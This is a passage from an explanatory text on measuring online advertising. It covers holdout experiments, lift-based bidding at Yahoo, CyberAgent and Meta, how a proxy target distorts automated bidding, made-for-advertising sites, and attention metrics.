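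These advertisers were large, established firms, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not carry over to small firms or new products. The effect of ads is easier to detect for a new product with few existing sales, because the sales data has less noise. Counting purchases instead of dollars also reduces noise, because a huge order then counts the same as a small one, but you can't tell from the count alone whether the ads paid for themselves.

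Comparing two campaigns is even harder than measuring one. If an agent divides the same number of people among two test groups and two control groups, the difference between the two effects has four times the variance of a single effect measured on everyone. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) gives the sample-size formulas for such comparisons.

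Tests can also go wrong in execution. MediaMath, a company whose software bids on ad slots for advertisers, assigned people to test or control before it submitted a bid, because no client wanted to pay for an ad slot and leave it unused. But some bids for the test group lose, and rivals tend to outbid MediaMath for the most valuable people, so comparing only the people who saw the ad with the control group would be misleading. People also own several devices and delete their cookies, so one person can end up in both groups. If an ad raises the purchase rate from 2% to 3%, but half the control group sees it on another device, the control rate becomes 2.5% and the measured effect halves.

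Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*, blame problems like these for most earlier tests among MediaMath's clients finding no effect or a negative one. Their technical points are sound, but they also argue that such results contradict the billions of dollars advertisers spend. That is a poor argument, because the tests are supposed to evaluate that spending.

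### Why good records don't replace experiments

Because experiments are demanding, advertisers often compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. In 2008 the president of comScore, a measurement company, called this method straightforward in the *Harvard Business Review* and reported a 300% improvement among those who had seen the ads. Lewis and Rao cite the article to show that the method they criticise is really used.

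They also estimate how badly the method can fail. If an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, the ad breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They then suppose that the targeted people were 10% more likely to buy even without the ad, and calculate that this difference would be 600 times the effect of the ad. That figure is right only if 10% means ten percentage points, which would be a large difference. If the ordinary purchase rate is 5% and the targeted people's rate is a tenth higher, the gap is half a percentage point, or 30 times the effect of the ad, which is still enough to ruin the comparison.

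A platform that knows enough about its users may be able to adjust for such differences. Researchers at Northwestern University and Facebook tested this by trying to reproduce the results of randomised experiments without using the control groups' data. In the experiments, when a campaign won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up's ad instead. The control group therefore saw the ads it would have seen if the campaign had not existed.

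*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 campaigns from 2015. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three with every method the researchers tried. The error was usually in the advertiser's favour.

A larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), covered 663 experiments and used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would convert. It used two methods. Propensity score matching compares people who saw the ad with others who seemed equally likely to see it but didn't. Double machine learning predicts who sees the ad and who buys, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ads raised the conversion rate of the people who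 saw them.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A 5% lift means that the ads caused about 5 of every 100 purchases by people who saw them. The estimate would have been 19 with double machine learning and 39 with matching. Both methods did worst on remarketing campaigns, which show ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser, like the cart group in the boot example.

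Gordon and colleagues think the problem is missing data rather than an inadequate model. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, which platforms generally don't keep for later measurement. One of the three authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, which sells the advertising and runs the experiments. But the finding that ads cause far fewer sales than other methods suggest goes against Meta's commercial interest, so that connection is a weak reason to distrust it.

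The most direct evidence on attributed conversions comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026), which examined 2,226 experiments on Meta. Conversions credited under a seven-day last-click rule explained 19% of the variation between campaigns in caused conversions per dollar. A model trained on past experiments explained 88% of that variation in campaigns outside its training data. Last-click conversions were among the model's inputs, so they contain useful information, but an agent that maximises them will often put its money in the wrong campaign.

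### Famous brands, rivals and short tests

Critics can reasonably object that eBay was a special case, because it was so well known and ranked so high in the free results that anyone looking for it would find it. A replication at Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site with weaker free rankings, supports this objection. When Edmunds turned off ads on searches for its own name, free results recovered less than half of the paid traffic, according to *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025).

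The same paper reviews two more experiments, both designed mainly to study how one firm's search ads affect its competitors. Golden and Horton (2020) found that 63% of paid clicks were additional and 37% would have come through free results. Simonov and Hill (2019) found a similar rate of substitution, about 38%. These results show that brand ads can bring in additional clicks, but fewer than attribution credits to them. If 63% of clicks are additional and a click costs $1, each additional click costs $1.59.

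A rival can also buy ads on a firm's name. If the rival's ad would otherwise sit above the firm's free link, some customers may never scroll down to that link, so paying for the top position is partly a defence. Its value depends on how many people the rival would divert, which the firm can test by turning off its own ad while the rival's is running. The defence may be wasteful for the industry as a whole, since two firms that bid on each other's names can both end up paying for customers they already had.

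Competition from rivals doesn't fully explain why retailers keep buying brand ads. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes how retailers advertising on Microsoft's Bing responded after the press covered the eBay results. Among those whose names competitors did not regularly bid on, which put them in much the same position as eBay, only 11% stopped their brand ads. Some of the others may have had good reasons to continue. But brand ads look very effective in a report of attributed sales, so a marketing manager who stops them makes that report look worse.

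The eBay tests were also short, and a customer who discovers eBay through an ad may keep buying for years. The data for the regional test cover 113 days, including the period before eBay turned the ads off. For the non-brand ads to break even, later purchases would have had to bring in another 63 cents for every dollar spent on ads, on top of the 37 cents during the test. That is possible for ads that reach new customers but much less plausible for ads shown to the frequent users who accounted for most of the ad spending. This suggests that eBay's mistake was more in paying to reach those users than in advertising at all.

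Performance Max makes these questions harder to examine because Google's software chooses which searches to buy, and it can include searches for the advertiser's own name. Those searches tend to show a high ROAS, so they can lift a campaign's average to its target while the rest of the money buys much weaker traffic. An advertiser can exclude its own name and see how far the reported ROAS falls, which shows how much of the credited revenue came from brand searches. The advertiser still needs a holdout experiment to learn how many sales the ads caused, whether from brand searches or others.

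## Bidding for the sales that ads cause: from Yahoo's tests to Meta's incremental attribution

Most of eBay's spending on non-brand search ads went on people who would have bought anyway. An advertiser can try to avoid this by having its agent base each bid on how much the ad would change a person's chance of buying. Yahoo researchers published a trial of the idea in 2016, and Meta has sold a version of it since 2025. The bid is simple to calculate once that change has been estimated, but nobody can check the estimate for any single person. The company that runs the software may also earn less by bidding this way.

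### From the chance of buying to the change in it

A lift bid is the value of a sale multiplied by the difference the ad makes:

b = V · (p₁ − p₀)

V is the value of a sale to the advertiser before subtracting the cost of the ad, p₁ is the chance that the person buys after seeing the ad, and p₀ is the chance that they buy without seeing it.

Suppose a sale is worth $50. One user has a 10% chance of buying with the ad and 9% without it. Another has a 4% chance with the ad and 1% without it. An agent that maximises attributed sales multiplies $50 by p₁, the chance of a sale with the ad, so it bids $5 for the first user and $2 for the second. An agent that bids for lift multiplies $50 by the increase in that chance due to the ad, so it bids $0.50 and $1.50. If each ad slot costs $1.20, the first agent buys both for $2.40 and causes sales worth $2.00 on average. The lift bidder buys only the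 second slot and gains $0.30 on average.

Lewis and Wong (2018) point out in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* that bidding for the sales ads cause changes only how advertisers value an ad, not their bidding strategy. Budgets, pacing and first-price auctions still need the same treatment.

The new valuation is much more sensitive to prediction errors. If a model estimates the first user's chance of buying with the ad at 11% instead of 10%, the attributed bid rises by a tenth, from $5.00 to $5.50, but the lift bid doubles, from $0.50 to $1.00.

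### Yahoo's trial

No log shows what the same person did both with and without an ad, so a model can't learn the ad's effect directly. In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016) trained a single model to predict whether a person would take the advertiser's desired action, based on recent behaviour that included how many of the advertiser's ads the person had seen. At each auction the software made one prediction from the person's actual history and another with an extra ad added, and used the difference as the estimated lift.

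The training examples came from all users at random moments, whether or not they had seen an ad. This mattered because more than 90% of the actions in a typical campaign came from people to whom Yahoo had shown none of the advertiser's ads.

For the trial, the researchers randomly split users into three equal groups. The first saw no ads from the test campaigns. One bidder bought ads for the second group according to the predicted chance of an action, and another bought ads for the third according to predicted lift. Five advertisers took part, each with its budget divided equally between the two bidders. The campaigns ran for a week, and the researchers counted actions for three weeks from the start.

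| Advertiser | Actions without ads | Caused by attributed bidding | Caused by lift bidding | Credited to each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 72 | 184 | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 73 | 157 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 39 | 71 | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 124 | 579 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 500 |

Lift bidding caused between 82% and 367% more actions for the same advertiser spending. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smaller numbers are hard to interpret without them. For Advertiser 3, the two bidders differ by 32 actions, while chance alone would move that difference by about 55 in either direction. The 367% for Advertiser 4 comes from dividing by 124, a count only about two standard errors from zero. One person can also trigger the tracking code several times, which makes the counts noisier. But chance doesn't easily explain the gaps for Advertisers 4 and 5, and lift bidding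 caused more actions in all five comparisons.

The last column is the same for both bidders because each advertiser paid a fixed price per credited action and spent both halves of its budget. A report of attributed actions would therefore have made the two bidders look equally good. Attribution also credited Advertiser 3's ads with about six times as many actions as attributed bidding seems to have caused, and missed more than half of the actions it caused for Advertiser 5.

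In this trial, Xu and colleagues raised the lift bidder's bids above what the plain formula gives, because its rivals mostly bid on attributed sales and bids of $0.50 and $1.50 would seldom have won. They multiplied each bid by the average action rate divided by the average lift. For the two users above, those averages are 7% and 2%, so the multiplier is 3.5 and the bids become $1.75 and $5.25. These add up to $7, as the attributed bids did. The adjustment changes who sees the ads without reducing the total the agent offers, and it can lead the agent to offer $5.25 for an effect worth $1.50. The trial is good evidence that lift bidding can use a given budget better, but it didn't test whether the budget was worth spending.

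### Why the bidder loses money

In the trial, Yahoo paid for the ad slots and collected a fee for each credited action. Suppose the fee is $50 and each slot costs $3. The attributed bidder buys the slot for the first user, which brings Yahoo an expected $5 in fees and a $2 profit. The adjusted lift bidder buys the slot for the second user, which brings Yahoo only $2 in expected fees and a $1 loss, although that ad causes three times as many sales as the first.

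Xu and colleagues prove that this conflict is general, using a case where two bidders compete only with each other in second-price auctions. The attributed bidder bids α · p₁ and the lift bidder bids β · Δp, where Δp is the lift and α and β are fixed multipliers. When the lift bidder wins, it pays its rival's bid, which is exactly α per expected credited sale. The attributed bidder wins only when β · Δp is less than α · p₁, and it pays β · Δp, so it pays less than α per expected credited sale. The lift bidder therefore always pays more for the same credit.

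The advertiser gains for a related reason. The ratio of lift to purchase chance (Δp/p₁) is above α/β for every user the lift bidder wins and below α/β for every user the attributed bidder wins. If the lift estimates are correct and the two bidders get credit for equal numbers of sales, the lift bidder must have caused more of them.

Yahoo's costs in the trial fit the proof. Yahoo spent between 1.2% and 37.8% more on ad slots under lift bidding, even though each display was cheaper because the bidder avoided some of the users its rivals wanted most. Across the five campaigns, it spent about 9% more on slots, and the ads caused about 160% more actions. Advertisers would presumably have willingly covered the extra 9%, but a fixed fee per credited action gave them no way to do so.

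As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose scaling the fee by the share of the sale that the ad caused, Δp/p₁. That share is 10% for the first user and 75% for the second, so the fees become $5.00 and $37.50. Multiplying these by the chances of a sale, 10% and 4%, gives expected fees of $0.50 and $1.50. A platform that cares only about its own income would now make the original lift bids. But nobody observes the share for an individual sale, so the advertiser would have to accept invoices based on estimates from a model that the platform would probably have built.

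### Random bids and store visits

Yahoo's model learned from past campaigns that had used targeting to choose who saw the ads. If keen customers saw more ads than other people, the model could attribute their keenness to the advertising.

Lewis and Wong, who worked at Netflix, proposed to remove this bias by sometimes deciding at random whether to submit a bid. Economists call the random decision an instrumental variable, because it can affect purchases only by changing how many ads people see. Suppose people for whom the software may bid see half an ad more on average than the others, and their purchase rate is 0.1 percentage points higher. One ad then raises the rate by about 0.2 points. The most the advertiser should bid for an ad is this effect times the profit on a sale. For a $100 sale with a 30% margin, that is 0.2% of $30, or 6 cents.

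Their method also tracks how the effect of each ad fades over hours or days. Timing matters because agents often stop showing ads to people who have just bought. In daily totals, buyers may then appear to have seen fewer ads than everyone else, as if the ads had discouraged them from buying.

With random bidding, the software sometimes passes up an ad worth buying, and the estimates are noisier than those from ordinary correlations. Lewis and Wong would therefore use the correlations wherever they agree with the experimental estimates. They predict a significant improvement in the return on advertising but do not measure it.

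In *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022), working at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, instead weighted the old campaign data to correct its bias. If only one in 50 people of a certain kind had seen an ad, each person of that kind who saw it counted 50 times in training the model. This removes the bias only if the recorded facts about people explain who saw the ads, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that they did in Facebook's case.

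A few rare cases can receive enormous weights and dominate the model, so one version of the system clipped the most extreme 0.1% of values. (As printed, the formula caps the largest probabilities, which produce the smallest weights, so it may contain a mistake.)

CyberAgent charged advertisers per click, so each bid could balance the advertiser's interest with CyberAgent's income. The software did this by multiplying the estimated lift by the predicted chance of a click.

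The live test lasted one week from 29 September 2020. It had five groups of about 267,000 smartphone users. One group saw no ads, and a different bidder bought ads for each of the others on behalf of a department-store company. Location data from phone apps showed who visited the stores.

Moriwaki and colleagues report that each visit caused by ads cost about 2% as much with lift bidding as with the company's usual bidder. That figure almost certainly overstates the advantage of lift bidding. Each lift bidder had only a tenth of the usual bidder's budget, and visits in its group rose four to five times as much. For the clipped version, dividing 0.1 by 4.4 gives the published ratio of 0.023. A bidder with a smaller budget can often buy the cheapest and most responsive opportunities first, so any bidder with a tenth of the money might have looked more efficient.

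The rise in visits is also uncertain. Visits were 0.4% higher with the usual bidder than in the group that saw no ads, and 1.5% to 1.8% higher with the lift bidders. The standard error of each average was about 1.6%, so the test doesn't show that any of the four bidders caused visits. The cost per caused visit was slightly lower without clipping. With the two corrected bidders, CyberAgent spent little more than half the usual share of its income on ad slots, which suggests that a platform that charges per click can use lift bidding without losing money.

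### Meta's incremental attribution

Meta controls its own ad auctions and can learn from years of holdout experiments, which it calls lift tests. It first announced an opt-in setting for incremental conversions in 2024. PPC Land's *Meta tests profit based ROAS optimization for advertisers* (2025) reports that Incremental Attribution was part of a wider expansion of tools that Meta announced on 4 June 2025.

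Under a standard attribution setting, Meta's software looks for people who will convert within a set time after seeing or clicking an ad. With the new incremental attribution setting, a model estimates which conversions the ad caused, and the software looks for more of those. The model was trained on controlled lift tests, according to Boolean Maths' *Understanding Meta's New Incremental Attribution*.

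In the earlier boot-shop example, an accurate model would count each sale to someone who had left boots in a cart as about 0.09 of a conversion (10 of 110) and each sale to someone who read about hiking as about 0.67 (20 of 30). The software would then prioritise the hiking readers.

Gordon and colleagues succeeded in predicting the results of Meta's experiments, which gives some reason to think this is possible. But their model made predictions for whole campaigns, while Meta's software must choose between individual people, and the experiments provide much less information about each person.

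Boolean Maths also says that Meta compares people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. Used alone, this method would be much weaker, as Gordon and colleagues' results for matching showed. Lift tests could correct such errors, but the blog describes Meta's implementation as a black box, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the tests correct them.

Meta's claims about the benefit have varied. When it first announced the setting, advertisers in its tests had averaged over 20% more incremental conversions, according to Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*. Loomer, who writes about advertising on Meta, wasn't sure how different the results would be from optimising for clicks. Retail Times later quoted a figure of 46% from testing. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its latest model was producing 24% more incremental conversions than its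 standard attribution model.

These figures could all be correct if they come from different advertisers or versions of the model. But Meta gave investors no sample size, test design or margin of error for the 24%. Meta said the product had reached an annual run-rate of several billion dollars within seven months of launch. That shows many advertisers were willing to use it, which is weak evidence that it works.

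Even a real 24% gain may not make a campaign profitable. It would cut the boot shop's cost per extra sale from $80 to about $65, which is still more than twice what the shop makes on a pair.

### When the seller measures its own results

Meta sells the ads, chooses who sees them, trains the model that estimates which sales they caused, and reports the total. This arrangement gives advertisers reason for distrust, but the total could be inflated even if Meta is honest.

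Suppose the ads have the same true effect on everyone, but the model overestimates it for some people and underestimates it for others. Software that maximises predicted lift will pick the people whose response the model overestimates. If the same model then counts the incremental conversions, it will show an improvement even though the ads cause no more sales than before. This is Goodhart's law again, because predicted lift is still a proxy, though a better one than attributed sales.

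A new randomised test avoids this circularity. Facebook used a suitable design to assess software that chooses where ads appear, according to a confidential company presentation that later became a court exhibit. Each version of a campaign has its own holdout group, because two versions may reach very different audiences. Meta's 24% deserves considerable trust if it comes from tests of this kind on a fair selection of advertisers, but very little if it comes from the model's own count.

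Agencies' trials don't settle the question. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on 1M in Ad Spend* compared Meta's figures with Google Analytics and concluded that only 67% of the conversions were incremental. But Google Analytics assigns credit for conversions without testing whether ads caused them, so the comparison can't show how many were incremental. Seer's advice not to trust Meta's numbers blindly is still sensible.

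Meta's reporting of ordinary attributed revenue is also in dispute. In August 2025 Adweek reported that a former product manager on Meta's Shops ads, which promote stores inside Facebook and Instagram, had brought a whistleblower claim to a London employment tribunal. The former manager alleged that Meta had overstated the return on these ads, partly by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta said that allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices were without merit and that it was defending the case.

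The allegation shows how much reported ROAS can depend on the definition of revenue, though it doesn't concern Incremental Attribution. If a customer pays $100 for boots, $8 for postage and $10 in tax, counting the whole payment as revenue instead of just the price of the boots raises the reported ROAS of the same sale by 18%.

Meta deserves some credit because it let outside economists publish unflattering results from its experiments. It also wants advertisers to come back, and large advertisers can check its claims against their own accounts.

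An advertiser that wants such a check can randomly assign regions to three groups like Yahoo's. It would run no Meta ads in the first group, ads with standard attribution in the second and ads with incremental attribution in the third. Meta's software would still decide who sees the ads, but the advertiser would count the orders in its own records. Like any comparison of two campaigns, this test would need many customers.

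### Correcting the target by experiment

Many advertisers can't change how a platform's model values a sale, but they can change the target they give it. They measure what share of credited revenue the ads really caused, then raise the target to make up for the rest:

platform target = required true return / incremental share

If 40% of credited revenue is incremental and the firm needs a true return of 200%, the platform target must be 500%. At that target, the platform credits $1,000 of ads with $5,000 of revenue, of which $2,000 is incremental.

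An error in the share causes an error in the target. If the share could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, the correct target could be from 800% to 364%. Even a perfectly measured share describes only the ads that the agent was buying during the experiment, and a new target makes it buy different ads.

Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 on recent visitors to the shop's site and $1,000 on new prospects. The visitors bring in $6,000 of credited revenue, of which the ads caused $1,200. The prospects bring in $2,500, of which the ads caused $2,200. Overall, the ads caused exactly 40% of the credited revenue, so the firm sets the target at 500%. The agent can reach it most easily by keeping all the advertising to visitors and cutting spending on prospects to $400:

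| | Spending | Credited revenue | Caused revenue | Incremental share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $2,000 | $8,500 (425%) | $3,400 (170%) | 40% |
| After the 500% target | $1,400 | $7,000 (500%) | $2,080 (149%) | 30% |

The agent has met its new target, and the true return has fallen from 170% to 149%. The firm could have earned 220% by advertising only to prospects, but the higher target pushed the agent in the other direction. (For simplicity, the example assumes that returns within each group don't change with spending.)

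The share won't always fall. Lower bids may remove some ads that had little effect, and the first dollars spent on a group often achieve more than the last. The firm has to rerun the experiment after changing the target, and small changes are safer.

Separate targets help too. In the example, visitors have an incremental share of 20%, so their target should be 1,000%, which the ads fall far short of. Prospects have a share of 88%, so their target should be only 227%, which the ads already beat. Lewis and Wong suggest taking this further for advertisers who must use someone else's bidding software. The advertiser reports only the part of each sale's value that the ads probably caused, and the software maximises that. Lewis and Wong would still prefer to build the causal estimate into the bidder, which has more detail about each ad.

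Frequent testing has become easier for small firms since Google lowered the minimum spending for its incrementality tests to $5,000 in 2025, but a test this small can be very noisy. For the typical retailer that Lewis and Rao described, $5,000 would reach about 36,000 people, and an ordinary comparison with a control group of the same size would fail to detect the effect of a healthy campaign about nine times in ten. A shop that puts the result straight into the formula could double or halve its target purely by chance.

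## Made-for-advertising websites: viewability and attention as targets

A company that sells breakfast cereal through supermarkets has no order page, so it can't tell an ad platform when someone buys a box. Its ads may take months to work if they mainly help people recognise the packet on the shelf. A holdout experiment might detect the effect in regional sales, but only long after the ad auctions. Brand advertisers, who want people to remember them rather than order at once, therefore often ask their agents for ads that people could see, videos that play to the end, or seconds of attention.

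Viewability is the usual starting point. The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body that audits audience measurement, counts a display ad as viewable if at least 50% of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second after it loads. A video ad needs two continuous seconds. The browser tab must be in front. Advertisers can negotiate stricter terms with sellers.

The standard makes sense as a filter, because the cereal company loses nothing by refusing to pay for an ad that nobody scrolls down to. It is much weaker as a target, because an agent that maximises viewable ads per dollar treats every ad that passes as equally good. A banner that is half visible for one second counts as much as a full-page ad that someone reads for ten.

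### How sites built to carry ads passed the test

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites buy visitors cheaply and make money by showing them many ads. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, drew wide attention to them with its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023).

Few people seek these sites out, so their owners buy traffic through sensational links on social networks or below articles on reputable sites. They then fill the pages with ads, usually with a ratio of ads to content at least twice the internet average. Suppose each visitor costs 5 cents and clicks through a 15-page slideshow with six ads per page. At $1.50 per thousand ads, the 90 ads bring in 13.5 cents. An ordinary article with four ads would bring in 0.6 cents, less than the visitor cost, so the business depends on showing each visitor many ads.

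Crowded pages can pass the viewability test. If a slot stays on screen for a minute and loads a new ad every ten seconds, it produces six viewable ads, even if the visitor looks at none of them. A video player pinned to the corner of the window stays in view while the visitor scrolls, so it easily meets the two-second threshold. If the video starts automatically with the sound off, it will often play to the end. ANA reports higher completion rates on MFA sites than elsewhere.

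Visitors to MFA sites are mostly real people, so the sites pass filters against bots and faked clicks like those in Uber's app-install campaigns. Someone who checks a site by hand may also miss the problem. Jounce Media, which researches the supply of ad space, found that many MFA sites remove ads for people who visit directly and fill the page with them for people who arrive through a link.

The ads also cost 25% less per thousand than ads on other sites, so a dollar bought a third more viewable ads even if both kinds of site passed the test equally often. An agent with a viewability target was following its instructions when it bought them. But by Jounce's estimate, an ad on an MFA site was at least 50% less likely than the internet average to get credit for a sale, so each credited sale cost roughly 1.5 times as much, even at the lower ad price. Attributed sales are a poor guide to what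 ads cause, as eBay found, but here they would have steered an agent away from sites that viewability made attractive.

### What the 2023 study measured

Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part in ANA's study, but only 21 cleared the legal hurdles and obtained detailed records of their own ads. Those records covered $123 million of spending and about 35 billion ads between September 2022 and January 2023. The researchers compared part of the data with a list of 4,500 MFA sites from the data company DeepSee. The listed sites received 21% of the ads and 15% of the spending. Every advertiser had spent money on them, from 0.13% to 42% of its total.

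With a range that wide, an average over 21 companies is a weak basis for ANA's estimate that the sites took $10 billion a year worldwide. The companies also had better access to their data than most, which may have made them more careful buyers.

Interviews in ANA's preliminary report, published that June, help explain why so much money went to made-for-advertising sites. Agencies' performance pay often depended on how much they saved the client. One agency consultant said that if one route to the same kind of ad space cost 20% more than another, they would cut the more expensive route. Half of the prices in the data were $3 or less per thousand ads.

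Across all sites in the study, 85% of the ads that allowed measurement were viewable, and ANA describes the rates on MFA sites as good. TAG (2026), an industry group that works against ad fraud, later compared clean sites with "AI slop", meaning low-value pages that AI mass-produces to earn ad money. It found that 88% of the ad space on slop pages also counted as MFA. On these pages, 77.2% of ads were viewable, compared with 74.9% on clean sites, and 0.05% of traffic was fake, compared with 0.32%. Because viewability was slightly higher on the slop pages, raising the viewability requirement would not reliably keep an agent off them.

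### What lists changed and what the metric didn't

Spending on MFA sites has since fallen sharply. The ANA's latest quarterly benchmark, for the third quarter of 2026, covers 102 marketers and $175.5 million in spending. Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* reports that MFA sites received 0.4% of that, down from 1.3% in the previous quarter.

The reported share for made-for-advertising websites fluctuates. Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown* gives a median of 2.3% for early 2025 and 0.8% for the following quarter. ANA (2025) announced 0.39% for the third quarter of 2025, while ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* itself put the share at 0.5%. About 1% is a fair summary of the period since mid-2025.

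Part of the fall from 15% comes from a change in what the advertisers buy. Connected TV, which is television delivered over the internet, made up 41.6% of spending in the latest benchmark, and ANA says it has no MFA activity. If 15% of the remaining spending still went to MFA sites, they would take almost 9% of the total, so this change explains only part of the fall. The benchmark's categories add up to 100%, so it seems to count each dollar only once, and some MFA ads may be counted in the 19.1% of spending that nobody could measure. The true MFA share could therefore be a good deal higher than the reported one and still be far below 15%.

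A move to private deals, where chosen buyers trade with chosen sellers, can't explain much either. These deals rose from 64.5% to 87.8% of spending in one quarter of 2025, but they offered little protection in the 2023 study, since 14% of the money spent through them went to MFA sites, compared with 19% in open auctions.

The more likely explanation is that buyers and exchanges began to block the sites by name. Before June 2023, 8% of the companies in an ANA survey tracked their MFA spending. By that autumn, 21% did, and another 33% planned to. GroupM, a large media-buying company, announced new protections, and many technology firms began to sell blocking tools.

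The one-second and two-second tests stayed the same, and TAG's comparison shows that they still don't detect bad pages. An advertiser that dropped its list but kept its viewability target would give the agent the same reason as before to buy ads on MFA sites again. Some advertisers may never have stopped, since at least one in the benchmark still spent 28.7% of its money on MFA sites in the second quarter of 2025.

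Exclusion lists, which name the sites an agent may not use, can probably stop most MFA spending in the short run, although ANA calls them a futile endeavour because there are thousands of MFA sites and new ones appear every day. In ANA's own data, the top 500 MFA sites took 98% of all MFA spending, so a list of those 500 would have stopped nearly all of it that month. Someone would have to keep updating the list, because owners can open new sites under new names.

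ANA prefers inclusion lists, which name the only sites an agent may use. In 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, with no loss on its performance measures. General Motors tried lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites and also saw no harm. These results show that most of the sites were unnecessary. However, a company that measures performance by viewability or clicks could cut good sites as well as bad ones without noticing.

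ANA (2026) reported that in the second quarter, the advertisers with the most efficient spending used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the rest. It took this as support for a smaller, curated selection. One quarter later, the efficient group used 63,420 and the others 37,653. If the relationship can reverse that quickly, the number of sites and apps probably isn't what makes spending efficient.

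ANA has also built the exclusion into a new measure, the cost of a thousand ads that are measurable, viewable, free of detected fraud and not on MFA sites. By this measure, the less efficient advertisers paid $13.80 in the second quarter of 2026 and the more efficient ones paid $11.94, even though the less efficient group paid less per thousand when all ads were counted ($6.55 against $7.90). This is a better target than viewability, but it depends on an up-to-date list of MFA sites. An agent that pursued it hard would look for cheap pages that pass every test but haven't been listed yet, such as the 12% of AI slop that falls outside existing MFA definitions.

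Lists also differ. TAG puts slop at 1.3% to 2.4% of open-web spending and MFA at 1.1%. If 88% of slop is also MFA, the upper estimate would imply an MFA share of at least 2.1%, so either the 88% is not a share of spending or the classifiers use different criteria.

### How an attention score is made

The most direct way to measure attention is eye tracking, in which a camera follows volunteers' gaze. *Attention Measurement Explainer* (2024), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, also describes sensors that count the people in a room, software that reads facial expressions, and recordings of heart rate or brain waves. All these methods need willing participants, so they cover a tiny fraction of the ads a company buys.

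Device signals are available for far more ads. They include how long an ad was on screen, how much of the screen it filled, how the visitor scrolled and whether the sound was on, but they don't show where the visitor was looking.

Vendors connect the two with a model. They record gaze and device signals together for the panel, fit a model that predicts the gaze from the signals, and then apply it to ads shown to everyone else. A simple version would be:

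expected attention = chance that someone looks × average seconds when they do

If the model predicts that 40% of people will look at a banner, for two seconds on average, the banner scores 0.8 seconds. An advertiser willing to pay $2.50 for a thousand seconds could then bid up to 0.2 cents for it, or $2 per thousand ads.

A site owner can raise the model's score by changing the signals it uses. A larger slot or a pinned player may raise the prediction even if no more people look. If the panel rarely visited such pages, the model has little data to correct the error, and an agent will favour the placements the model overestimates, as with Meta's predicted lift.

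Different models can also give different results for the same ad. EMARKETER's *Attention measurement inches toward credibility with new IAB and MRC standards* notes that vendors don't all use the same inputs. Karen Nelson-Field, who founded the attention-measurement company Amplified, said in MarTech's *What’s inside IAB and MRC’s attention measurement guidelines* that people still debate "what attention should represent and how it's defined".

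### What the guidelines require

IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines*, published in final form in November 2025, set rules for vendors and for MRC's audits. They don't endorse one method over the others, and AdExchanger's *IAB and MRC to collaborate on attention measurement accreditation* had already reported that vendors could get approval without eye tracking.

A compliant attention measure uses only viewable ads, excludes invalid traffic, and includes evidence that a person was present. It starts counting attention once the ad meets the viewability test. If someone looks at a banner from the moment it loads and turns away after 1.2 seconds, only the last 0.2 seconds count, because the banner takes one second to meet the test. Vendors may report the earlier attention separately if they label it non-standard. They must base any model on panel data or similar evidence that people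 were present, and they must validate the model.

Several of the IAB and MRC rules apply directly to bidding. The two bodies say that attention should not be used on its own to measure a campaign's results. They want forced and unskippable ads compared with suitable benchmarks, since people can't easily leave them. They also require anyone who uses attention to judge a channel to measure attention to the channel's own content. They warn that optimising for attention may affect the user's experience, and MFA pages harm that experience more than this wording suggests.

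### Whether more attention brings more recall or sales

The basic argument for attention metrics is good. A display ad that nobody looks at can hardly work, so attention ought to predict recall and sales better than viewability does. Attention metrics also distinguish between a banner that passes after one second and an ad that holds someone's attention for ten.

It is less clear how much the tenth second adds. IAB and MRC call for research into the correlation between attention and outcomes "(if any)", and say that the effect of attention may diminish or turn negative for some ads. They strongly encourage independent audits of any claimed link. IAB's caution carries some weight because many of its members would gain from wider use of attention metrics. Buyers seem to share this caution, given the low trust ratings in CIMM's survey.

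A correlation between attention and sales can't resolve this, because people who already eat the cereal may both look longer at its ads and buy more of it. eBay's regressions had the same problem. A better test would randomly assign people to two campaigns with equal budgets, one buying viewable ads and the other buying attention, and compare what the two groups remember and purchase.

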